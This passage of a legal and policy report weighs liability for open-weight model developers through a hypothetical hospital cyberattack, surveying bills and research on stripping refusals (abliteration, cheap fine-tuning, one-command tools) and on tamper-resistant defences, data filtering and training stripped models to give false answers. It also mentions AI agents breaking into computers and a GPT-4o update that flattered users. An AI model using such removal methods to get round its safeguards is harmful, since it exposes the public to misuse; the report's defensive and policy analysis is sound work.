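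Under the bill, a developer is not strictly liable for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification". A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the product's purpose, function, design or use, and that the developer had not authorised or reasonably anticipated when the product left its control.

Alder would struggle with both "solely" and "authorised". The model could attack networks before anyone removed its refusals, so the modification was not the only cause of the harm. And a licence that lets anybody modify the model looks like authorisation, which is also Alder's difficulty in Europe. Under the bill, courts should also infer an intended use from the target market and the manner of distribution if the developer specifies none, so a model offered to everybody for any purpose has a very broad intended use.

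Even a successful defence would protect Alder only from strict liability. The patient could still claim that Alder designed the model carelessly, though they would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design. The bill makes that claim easier to apply to AI by defining "design" to include training, testing, fine-tuning and unexpected skills that appear in the product. Alder therefore could not argue that its model's hacking ability was not part of the design.

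The modifier's position is similar under the EU directive. Removing refusals is easy to anticipate, so it may not count as a substantial modification, in which case the rule that makes substantial modifiers liable as developers would not apply. But the bill also treats anyone who "designs" or "produces" an AI system as a developer, and design includes fine-tuning, so the modifier would probably be liable on that basis. The bill makes no exception for hobbyists or people who charge nothing, so the volunteers who made the translation model would be liable on the same terms as a large company.

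The table applies the four bills to the hospital attack, assuming that Alder's model is large enough to be covered.

| Bill | Alder's liability for the altered copy | The stranger who removed the refusals | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Only for too little care before release, only for very large harms, and only in a suit by the state | No duties as a developer, because the fine-tuning was too small | Vetoed in 2024 |
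| ARCH Act | Strict, if the harm is catastrophic; probably limited to foreseeable harm within five years | Exempt, but ordinary law still applies | Template for state legislatures |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Strict, if the patient proves a defect | May be liable as another manufacturer | Template for state legislatures |
| AI LEAD Act | Strict for a dangerous defect; also liable for careless design | Probably liable as a developer | Introduced in 2025 and referred to committee |

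### The newer drafts in Congress

In autumn 2026 members of Congress turned their attention to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, after several had broken into other organisations' computers. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley called for new regulation, against the wishes of the White House and much of his own party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

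A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* says the draft aims to make it easier for injured people to sue developers for damages. Trahan's announcement, distributed by Targeted News Service, and Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) both describe its target as harm that developers' own agents cause.

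That focus suits a company that runs an agent on its own computers. It is harder to apply to open weights, because a model becomes an agent only when someone connects it to tools and gives it a task. If a stranger downloads Alder's model, adds the software that lets it act, and sends it to attack a hospital, it is hard to call the result Alder's agent. To cover such cases, a law would need to state that a developer remains responsible for agents built on weights it released. Otherwise, open developers would still face the same uncertain negligence rules they do now.

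Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a different approach on 19 November, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and outside checks for frontier developers, enforced through civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Targeted News Service reported that the sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December. They have not yet introduced a bill.

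The measures in the announcement would not compensate a patient, so they are closer to California's SB 53 than to the ARCH Act. Their effect on open developers will depend largely on whether the bill Congress eventually considers counts a stranger's fine-tuned version as the original developer's model. If it does, and the duties continue after release, an open developer could break the law simply because it cannot see what others are doing with its model. Limiting those duties to copies the developer controls, as SB 1047 did with its shutdown rule, would avoid this problem.

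These federal proposals will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The White House's opposite recommendation

In March 2026 the White House's National AI Legislative Framework recommended against making developers liable when third parties misuse their models. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) lists the framework as one of two federal proposals that could materially change the legal position of AI companies. The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it.

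If Congress did make it a law that overrode state law, a state could still adopt the ARCH Act, but the open-weight clause would lose most of its purpose. Alder would owe nothing for the hospital attack, however carelessly it had released the model, because a criminal carried out the attack. Alder might still be liable for accidents, such as a dosing error in an unaltered copy, since those involve no misuse.

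The recommendation would protect a developer that skipped every test as fully as one that took great care. It has intuitive appeal because the criminal is the real wrongdoer and Alder had no power to supervise them. But LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, had already told Senate leaders that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. A complete bar on liability for misuse would weaken that deterrent further, especially for open models, whose developers have no other continuing responsibility for how people use them.

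By October the administration was speaking more favourably about liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, both supported holding developers financially responsible under existing law, which they thought would work better than new rules. This is consistent with the administration's earlier position if developers are liable for harm that models cause by themselves, but not for harm that criminals cause with them. But existing law does not make that distinction, so a government that relies on it has to accept that developers will be liable for some misuse.

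The administration's new AI task force has also demanded more than a releasing developer can do. After Anthropic disclosed a security breach, the task force warned on 9 October that companies must disclose incidents immediately and act to "remedy any and all harm". A company that hosts its model can cut off access the same day, but Alder could not cut off copies that other people run.

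## How easily safeguards are removed from open models

In the hospital attack, a stranger strips the refusals out of Alder's model, and Alder's liability depends partly on how hard that was. Alder could fairly call it a remote possibility if it took a skilled team and a large budget, but the evidence strongly suggests that almost anyone could do it in an afternoon, so Alder should have planned for it. Researchers have been stripping refusals from open models since 2023, and the work has become cheaper and much simpler. It is less clear how much a stripped model can help a criminal.

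### Why trained refusals are shallow

A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training on enormous collections of text, which may include chemistry papers and discussions of network security. The developer later trains it, on far fewer examples, to refuse certain requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove from a model once it is there. Refusal training therefore has much more effect on whether a model answers than on what it knows.

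People remove refusals in two main ways. They fine-tune the model until it answers, or they edit its weights directly to suppress the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal, a method often called "abliteration". Direct editing involves no training, so it needs little computing power. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers still dispute how cleanly refusals separate from a model's other abilities. Removal can work even if the separation is imperfect.

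### From $200 to a few minutes

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises the best-known early results, which date from 2023. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues undid safety training with only about a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could weaken a model's refusals, and that fine-tuning on harmless examples could too.

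Chan, Bucknall and colleagues predicted in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) that falling costs would draw more people into misuse. They added that the models of the time did not seem to help much with a chemical attack.

The biggest change since then has been in the skill required. According to the security research company 10a Labs' study *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), removing a model's safeguards used to take a working knowledge of its internals. In late 2025 a programmer released a free tool that reduced the job to a single command. The NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the tool can finish in a few minutes. The head of an AI security company told NPR that this was once work for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with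 a $400 laptop could now do it. He presumably meant small models, since the largest open models do not fit on such a laptop.

Fine-tuning has also become cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to remove the safeguards from even a model that resists thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Easy removal of safeguards matters less if it ruins the model or exposes nothing dangerous. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, examines both possibilities. It defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

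They tested ten models from two families. Five were Meta's Llama-3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, and five were Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion. They stripped the models both by fine-tuning and by direct editing, except that their equipment could not handle direct editing of the largest Llama. Then they measured three things before and after removal:

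- **Compliance.** They posed 1,111 open-ended requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and counted how often each model answered.
- **Knowledge.** They used a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions on related science and computing. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them.
- **General quality.** They had another AI model grade the answers to 100 trivia questions, to see whether removal had damaged the model.

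The table gives the results for the Llama models, using the biology questions for the first two measures.

| | As released | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests answered | Usually under 5% | Up to 95% |
| Score on the knowledge test | About 55% for the smallest model, 85% for the largest | Almost unchanged |
| Quality of trivia answers | Taken as the baseline | 10 to 30 percentage points worse after fine-tuning; about the same after direct editing |

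The middle row supports the view that refusals are shallow. Neither Meta's safety training nor its removal reduced the models' knowledge.

To estimate the gap, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied the share of dangerous requests a model answers by its score on the knowledge test. Suppose the largest model, with a test score of 0.85, answers 5% of dangerous requests as released and 95% once its safeguards are stripped. Its combined score rises from about 0.04 to about 0.81. The smallest model, with a test score of 0.55, would reach only about 0.52 if it also answered 95% once stripped. As released, most of the models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, though Llama-3.3-70B scored higher because it answered many more dangerous requests than the others. Once stripped, the larger models scored higher, so the gap widened with size. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

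If a developer tests only the version it intends to publish, a small model and a very large one can look equally safe, even though the large one exposes far more harmful capability when somebody removes its refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. A patient suing Alder for negligence would want to know whether Alder had run such a test, since it is cheap compared with training the model.

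Fine-tuning models to remove refusals lowered the quality of their answers, but the loss was smaller in larger models, and direct editing caused hardly any (third row of the table). This weakens a defence Alder might raise, that removing refusals damages a model too badly for it to be much use to criminals.

The combined score is a rough measure, though, and its scale is a little misleading. A model with no dangerous knowledge would get 25% on the four-choice knowledge test by guessing. If it also answered every request, its combined score would be 0.25 instead of zero. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used in their place. They also studied only two model families, both with ordinary safeguards.

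### Tests on newer models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested nine kinds of alteration on each of 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions that other researchers had hardened against tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An alteration counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model had at least one qualifying alteration that pushed its score for harmful answers above 0.74.

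That is a worst-case figure, because Hossain and colleagues made forty attempts for each pairing of model and method and reported the most harmful result. An amateur might settle for a less harmful one. The 21 models also had at most 8 billion weights each, so they were far less capable than the best open models of 2026.

One of those more capable models barely needed its safeguards removed for some purposes. In July 2026 two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. If Alder had released a model like that, the hospital's attacker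 would not have needed the stranger to remove its refusals. Alder could no longer blame the stranger, and the criminal's own act would be the only intervening act between the release and the injury.

### Answering is not the same as knowing

All these tests can make a stripped model look more dangerous than it is, because a model may agree to explain how to make a weapon and then produce nonsense. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on how much ability a model could lose, some models scored as highly harmful even though the alteration had probably left them too damaged to be of practical use.

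Before releasing Apertus, a family of medium-sized open models, its developers removed the safeguards from versions of their model and asked for instructions for making indiscriminate weapons at home. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that these versions produced realistic-looking recipes, but none of those examined contained enough information to build a weapon at home or added anything to what is already on the web. The developers left out biological and nuclear weapons on the ground that a home attacker could not get the equipment or materials, so the test offers no reassurance about those. The result also should not be extended to much larger models, which know more.

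A study that counts every failure to refuse as a dangerous answer will exaggerate how many answers are dangerous. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares two automatic checks on about 91,000 answers to harmful requests, one that looked for an explicit refusal and one that judged whether the answer was unsafe. The checks disagreed on roughly a tenth of the answers. In 92% of those cases, the first check found no refusal but the second rated the answer safe.

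So the patient can use this evidence to show that Alder should have expected someone to remove the refusals. To show that removing them made any difference, the patient would need evidence about what Alder's particular model could do without them, and whether the criminal could have committed the crime without the model.

### How many stripped models are in circulation?

Many people do what the stranger in the example did. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original stripped models and 8,164 held compressed copies that are easier to run at home. Most of the rest were blends of several models. People published about 89 original stripped models a month before the one-command tool appeared, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

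Other counts differ because researchers use different definitions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) collected 8,608 repositories with a keyword search that also picked up models for role-play. Michigan Public reported over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

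None of these figures is a count of dangerous models. 10a Labs used a single AI model to classify the repositories and had no people check a sample, and many repositories contain the same model in a different format. But Sokhansanj tested whether the labels were meaningful by sending unsafe requests to 20 representative modified models, which complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Smaller modified models sometimes complied as readily as far larger ones.

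Many people want models with their safeguards removed for harmless reasons. Security researchers may need a model that will discuss malware, and some writers want one that will produce explicit fiction. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended such a model, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. An AI model did the classification, so the share is approximate.

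The copies also limit what a developer or download site can achieve by removing a stripped model. Other people had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average. Three accounts made just over half of the compressed copies. One of them, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but 10a Labs says copies of those models still circulate elsewhere.

### Hosted models can be stripped too

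Keeping the weights private does not make refusals reliable. Users can sometimes get past a hosted model's refusals with clever phrasing, and some providers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. Toh and Jain cite work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed the protections from a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service. Providers screen the training examples that customers upload, but Hossain and colleagues describe ways to disguise harmful ones.

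But a provider that notices the abuse can switch off the altered model or shut the whole service. OpenAI stopped accepting new organisations on its self-service fine-tuning platform in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI gave no safety reason for the closure in its notice. The developer of an open model could not disable fine-tuned copies in this way.

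Casper and colleagues give an example from the same company, OpenAI. In April 2025 it updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its largest open model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

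A developer that doesn't monitor its hosted fine-tuning service may therefore be careless in a way that a developer that releases its weights cannot be, because the host could have intervened.

### When refusals wear away by accident

Many people who weaken a model's refusals do so by accident. Suppose Birch, the company with the health app, fine-tunes Alder's model on medical questions. The app becomes better at medicine, but it also becomes more likely to tell a distressed user which combination of pills is lethal, and nobody at Birch notices.

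Seth and colleagues describe how fine-tuning a model on medical, legal or coding material can make it comply with requests it previously refused, even when none of the examples is harmful. They note that researchers have found this effect in several families of open models. A company that checked only whether its product had become good at medicine could easily miss the change.

Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe, though. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from. Three of the medical models had become less safe, but one, UltraMedical, had become consistently safer. Modifiers can therefore avoid the loss, at least sometimes, if they design the fine-tuning with safety in mind.

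*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited versions of small open models that other people had published. Eight relatives of a Llama model with 1 billion weights scored on average 4.9 points worse on safety than Meta's own safety-trained version. One of the eight was the raw model from before Meta's instruction training, and without it the average loss falls to about 3.1 points. Another scored 6.2 points better than Meta's version. A similar group based on a Qwen model showed no average loss. The sample deliberately included some unsafe versions along with ordinary ones, so even these modest figures do not measure the typical accidental loss. A Llama version that its maker advertised as abliterated lost only 1.9 points, which is another reason not to assume that every model with that label has actually lost its safeguards.

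An accident of this kind points to Birch as the defendant, rather than Alder as in the hospital case. There, the stranger who stripped Alder's model did so deliberately but is probably anonymous, so the patient turns to Alder and its decision to publish. Birch can be identified, has customers and may have insurance. It also chose the training examples and decided to sell the result. Seth and colleagues conclude that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the damage and repair it, which is close to saying that Birch is the cheapest cost avoider.

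Birch's precautions need not be expensive. It can run the side-by-side comparison that Hacker and Holweg suggest, using a set of harmful requests. If refusals have dropped, Birch can use repair methods that take only seconds, provided it still has suitable reference versions of the model. Han and Takahashi's own repair, which needs no retraining, raised the Llama group's average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the group had lost. Repairs can have side effects, such as making a model refuse innocent questions, so Birch would have to test again afterwards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), research for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, calls for several rounds of fine-tuning and testing to get a dependable estimate. That is a nuisance for a small company, but a minor one compared with the risk of a death.

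The Frontier AI Product Liability Act handles this case rather badly. Under its exception for routine fine-tuning, Alder would remain the manufacturer of a model that Birch had accidentally made less safe, though Birch could be liable too. That rule makes sense when nobody can find the modifier, but less sense when the modifier is a company that could have discovered the problem with a simple test.

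Alder may still deserve part of the blame. Since 2023, any developer of open models has had reason to know that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, but many small companies that download a model have never heard of this. Alder could easily include a warning in the model's documentation, with test requests to run after fine-tuning. If it left these out and advertised the model as safe to customise, Birch and the injured user would both have a fair complaint.

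Both kinds of removal can occur in the same case. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a well-meaning modifier who accidentally weakens a model and then offers it to the public, where a criminal finds it. Neither the modifier nor the criminal set out to remove a safeguard. The victim would have a claim against Birch for failing to test, and Birch would reply that the criminal's act was a superseding cause, as Alder does in the hospital case.

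## Whether safeguards can be built to survive release

Alder can answer the evidence about stripped refusals by arguing that no better safeguard was available. Every open developer has the same problem, and a company is hardly careless for leaving out a safeguard that nobody knows how to make. The patient therefore needs to show that a more durable safeguard existed and that Alder could have built it in. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would have courts consider this, and they already consider something similar under ordinary American law on defective designs.

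A durable safeguard would also give Alder some influence over copies it cannot see, because every copy of the weights would include it. That influence would be limited, since Alder could not adjust the safeguard after release when somebody discovered a new danger.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Most safety training prepares a model for dangerous requests, not for changes to its weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method meant to help safeguards survive such changes. TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training program fine-tunes a temporary copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would, making one small adjustment to the weights at each step. It then measures how well the safeguard survived and changes the original weights so that the next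 simulated attack will achieve less. It repeats this process hundreds of times.

A model full of random numbers would also resist tampering, so the program has to penalise lost usefulness as well. It looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

*a* × (failure of the safeguard after a simulated attack) + *b* × (loss of harmless ability)

The developer chooses *a* and *b*, which set how much usefulness it will give up for a more stubborn safeguard.

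Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, then tried 26 attacks on it, typically 500 steps long. On a four-choice test, the unprotected model got 70.5% right. Models with earlier safeguards recovered to between 61% and 66% after the attacks, but the TAR model reached only 35.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was less effective at preserving refusals. After attacks, models trained with TAR gave harmful answers 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for models with ordinary refusal training.

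TAR's developers warned that a developer might breach its duty of reasonable care if criminals could easily customise its model. But TAR did worse when other people tested it. Hossain and colleagues attacked a TAR model that its developers had published, and their most harmful result scored only 0.12 below the unprotected model's score of 0.88. Even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected model. Some of the gap came from ignoring the requested answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

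They also applied seven defences, including their own reconstruction of TAR, to three models each. None withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' general scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and those models still gave harmful answers when attacked.

### Defences that slow, block or sabotage later training

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences, including TAR, into two groups. Most try to make the model resist change, so that training on harmful examples makes little progress. The others let that training proceed but try to make it destroy the model's general ability, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model. Zloczower and colleagues think both groups share a weakness, because the developer has to commit to a defence based on limited assumptions about the attacker, who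 then decides how long to train.

They tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. On Llama 3.1, at the highest of three training speeds, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

One defence did hold on one model, Zephyr, whose harmfulness score never rose above 0.069. But the defended Zephyr started with a general score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary version, and a longer attack might have succeeded.

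In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two defences, TAR and the self-wrecking SEAM. Simple, well-known attacks weakened both, SEAM far more than TAR. On one set of harmful requests, the share answered rose from 2% to 73% for a Llama protected by SEAM, and from 5% to 26% for one protected by TAR. Like ordinary refusal training, these defences leave the harmful knowledge in the model. When Kuo and colleagues added further training against one of the attacks, attack success rates fell by 10% to 20%.

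Newer defences may do better. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER and reports that an attacker cannot easily break it just by training for longer on the same examples. But this result comes from the developers' own tests, and TAR also looked strong when its developers tested it. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences resist thousands of training steps or more, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred.

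### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker cannot extract knowledge that a model never learned, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training models from scratch on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons.

The researchers first had an AI model list technical terms from about 24,000 relevant documents, then used a simple program to search the training text for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further review. The rest went to a small classifier, which judged whether each document was about dangerous biology or merely mentioned, say, a pathogen. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model. For their strictest version, the researchers skipped the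 classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text.

The models had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens. When the filtered models could not compare multiple-choice options, they did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of material the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still showed substantial resistance to this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training.

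Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the dangerous knowledge either, whereas it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading safeguard that scrambles how a model internally processes harmful topics. A company like Birch, which fine-tunes a model without thinking about weapons, would be much less likely to restore this knowledge by accident.

The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the original training text. The attacker's main difficulty is therefore finding the right material, not paying for the computing. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. A specialist could probably assemble the papers but also has less need for the model.

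The defence is weaker when someone supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote questions based on the summaries of 1,000 biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no model they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied facts.

They note that someone who can find the right paper could read it directly, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires finding and combining a hundred papers. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a field but can search the web does worse at real tasks in that field than one with that knowledge.

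Nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need much stricter filtering of their training data, or whether they can infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. A developer may discover only after a long and expensive training run that its filter let too much through. Casper and colleagues also report that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, so one filter's success does not guarantee another's. Removing a whole field of science seems to work better than removing a narrow topic or a general tendency, such as rudeness.

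The worst gap for the patient on the ventilator is in computer security. The knowledge needed to break into a hospital's network overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to protect it, and Casper and colleagues list how to separate the two as an open question. A filter that made Alder's model useless to the criminal might also make it useless to the hospital's security staff.

### Making a stripped model lie

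In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026), who works at Microsoft, accepts that people will remove a model's refusals and tries to make the altered model untrustworthy. Russinovich trains the model to give fluent instructions with a critical mistake, such as the wrong quantity or temperature, once someone removes its refusals. During training, a program simulates that removal and rewards false answers only in that state. The training also teaches the unaltered model to keep refusing dangerous requests and answering ordinary ones as before.

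A control experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows that a model can behave differently depending on whether its refusals have been removed. One model produced the phrase in 0.55% of answers before removal and 99.98% afterwards.

Russinovich then tested the full method on eight models, using requests about chemical and biological weapons. Seven met targets set in advance. After stripping, 51% to 90% of their answers contained a mistake that would make the procedure fail, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for stripped models without the defence. An AI model judged the answers. A human expert confirmed about 86% of the fatal mistakes it had flagged in a sample, but also found mistakes it had missed, including in answers from undefended models. Adjusting for this roughly halves the estimated benefit.

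An attacker can partly get around the lies by asking the same question many times and comparing the answers. In small tests, this recovered a fully usable procedure for 8% of requests on one model and 62.5% on another. Further training on answers from a different stripped model also undid much of the defence. The method protects only new models, because an attacker who can download an earlier copy without the lies will use that instead.

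The false answers can themselves be dangerous, because a wrong temperature might cause an explosion. Russinovich found that 6.9% of the defended models' answers might have made the procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of the undefended models' naturally flawed answers. The defended models also gave false answers to other harmful requests that involve a procedure, beyond the weapons used in training. One model became somewhat more likely to give wrong values in ordinary laboratory work even before anyone stripped it.

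People who download a stripped copy for harmless reasons could therefore get false instructions without knowing it. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models, and thinks any release would need a clear warning about altered copies.

### Could Alder have chosen a safer design?

In most American states, someone who claims that a product was badly designed has to identify a reasonable alternative design. Under the usual version of the rule, given in the Restatement's 1998 volume on product liability, the alternative must have been feasible when the maker distributed the product, and it must have reduced the foreseeable risk enough that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The alternative doesn't have to be in use already, because an expert can testify that it would have worked. But courts consider how much it would have cost and how much less useful it would have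 made the product, and they reject an alternative that would have introduced other dangers just as great.

California's risk-benefit test is easier on claimants, because once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Product liability may not cover weights that a developer gives away, but a negligence claim would involve much the same comparison.

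| Method | Cost to usefulness | Could it be a reasonable alternative now? |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant training such as TAR | Large in independent tests | Probably not |
| Slowing, blocking or sabotaging later training | Varies; sometimes large | Probably not against criminals; perhaps against accidents |
| Filtering the training data | None measured on unrelated subjects; some loss in the filtered field is likely | Yes for biological weapons, if the developer plans it before training; doubtful for hacking |
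| Making a stripped model lie | Small in most ordinary uses, but false answers for innocent users of stripped copies | Not yet |

Filtering the training data is the safeguard most likely to survive release. Suppose a criminal uses a copy of Alder's model with its safeguards removed to make a biological weapon, and the victims sue. O'Brien and colleagues give a figure for filtering of 0.83% of the computing power used in training, so if training cost $50 million, the filter would have cost about $415,000. If the expected loss from such misuse was $5 million, as in the earlier example, the filter would pay for itself by removing about 8% of the risk. Alder would also have to count its model's lost usefulness to virologists and vaccine researchers, which could easily matter more than the computing cost.

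The filter is cheap only if Alder applies it before training. Once the model has learned the material, Alder would have to spend another $50 million to retrain it. A developer that started training before O'Brien and colleagues published their results in August 2025 therefore has a better excuse for not filtering than one that started a year later, even if both released their models on the same day.

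Other developers' practices are also evidence. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open models of 2025. Six developers mentioned selecting data for safety, at least briefly, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training, though some may have used methods they did not describe. Alder could defend not using TAR by pointing to industry practice, but would have more trouble defending a complete failure to filter training data.

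The hospital patient has a weaker case. Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to suppress knowledge of cybersecurity, and it held up fairly well in their own tests. The patient's expert could cite those results, but Alder's expert would point to the later tests, the loss of general ability and network defenders' need for that knowledge. On present evidence, Alder should win that argument in most states.

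The patient could propose hosted access as the alternative design, but a court might well see that as a different product, much as it would not call a convertible defective for lacking a fixed roof. The complaint that the developer should have hosted the model instead of releasing its weights fits better in the negligence claim.

The user of Birch's health app may have a better argument about design than the hospital patient, because a defence that fails against a determined attacker can still prevent accidents. Hossain and colleagues tested a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. After careful tuning, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Birch's accidental damage is closer to this weak attack than to a criminal's long one. If a developer could get the better result reliably and at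 little cost, it would struggle to justify leaving such a defence out of a model it advertised as safe to customise.

For deliberate misuse, the answer would be most likely to change if a large open model stayed safe when independent testers tried varied attacks, trained it for longer than the developer had planned for, and supplied outside information. The model would also have to remain nearly as useful as an unprotected one. If its safeguards prevented misuse for hacking, Alder could no longer argue that it had no better safeguard to use. Conversely, if large filtered models relearned dangerous biology within a few hundred training steps, or matched unfiltered models when given a search engine, the victims of a biological attack would lose their best alternative design.

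## How much danger an open release adds, and how a claimant would prove it

Suppose the patient persuades a jury that Alder was careless to publish its weights. Alder can still win if the criminal would have shut down the hospital anyway with somebody else's model. Policymakers ask a similar question when they assess a release's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that already posed by other models and tools. But they ask it before the release and about every possible attacker, while the patient has to answer it after the attack, about one criminal whom the police never identified.

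### Estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk, which they adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. For attacks on hospitals, an analyst would:

1. Describe the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources. A lone criminal and a foreign intelligence service would use a model differently.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had free tools for finding weaknesses in software.
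3. List the existing defences, such as layered security and rewards for people who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse than older tools or hosted models already do.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same models to find flaws first.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as whether defenders will keep better tools than attackers.

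Six of the seven earlier studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined did only part of this work. For example, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus but not check whether the same information is on the web. Such a study may be right about the danger, but on its own it doesn't show that the model added any.

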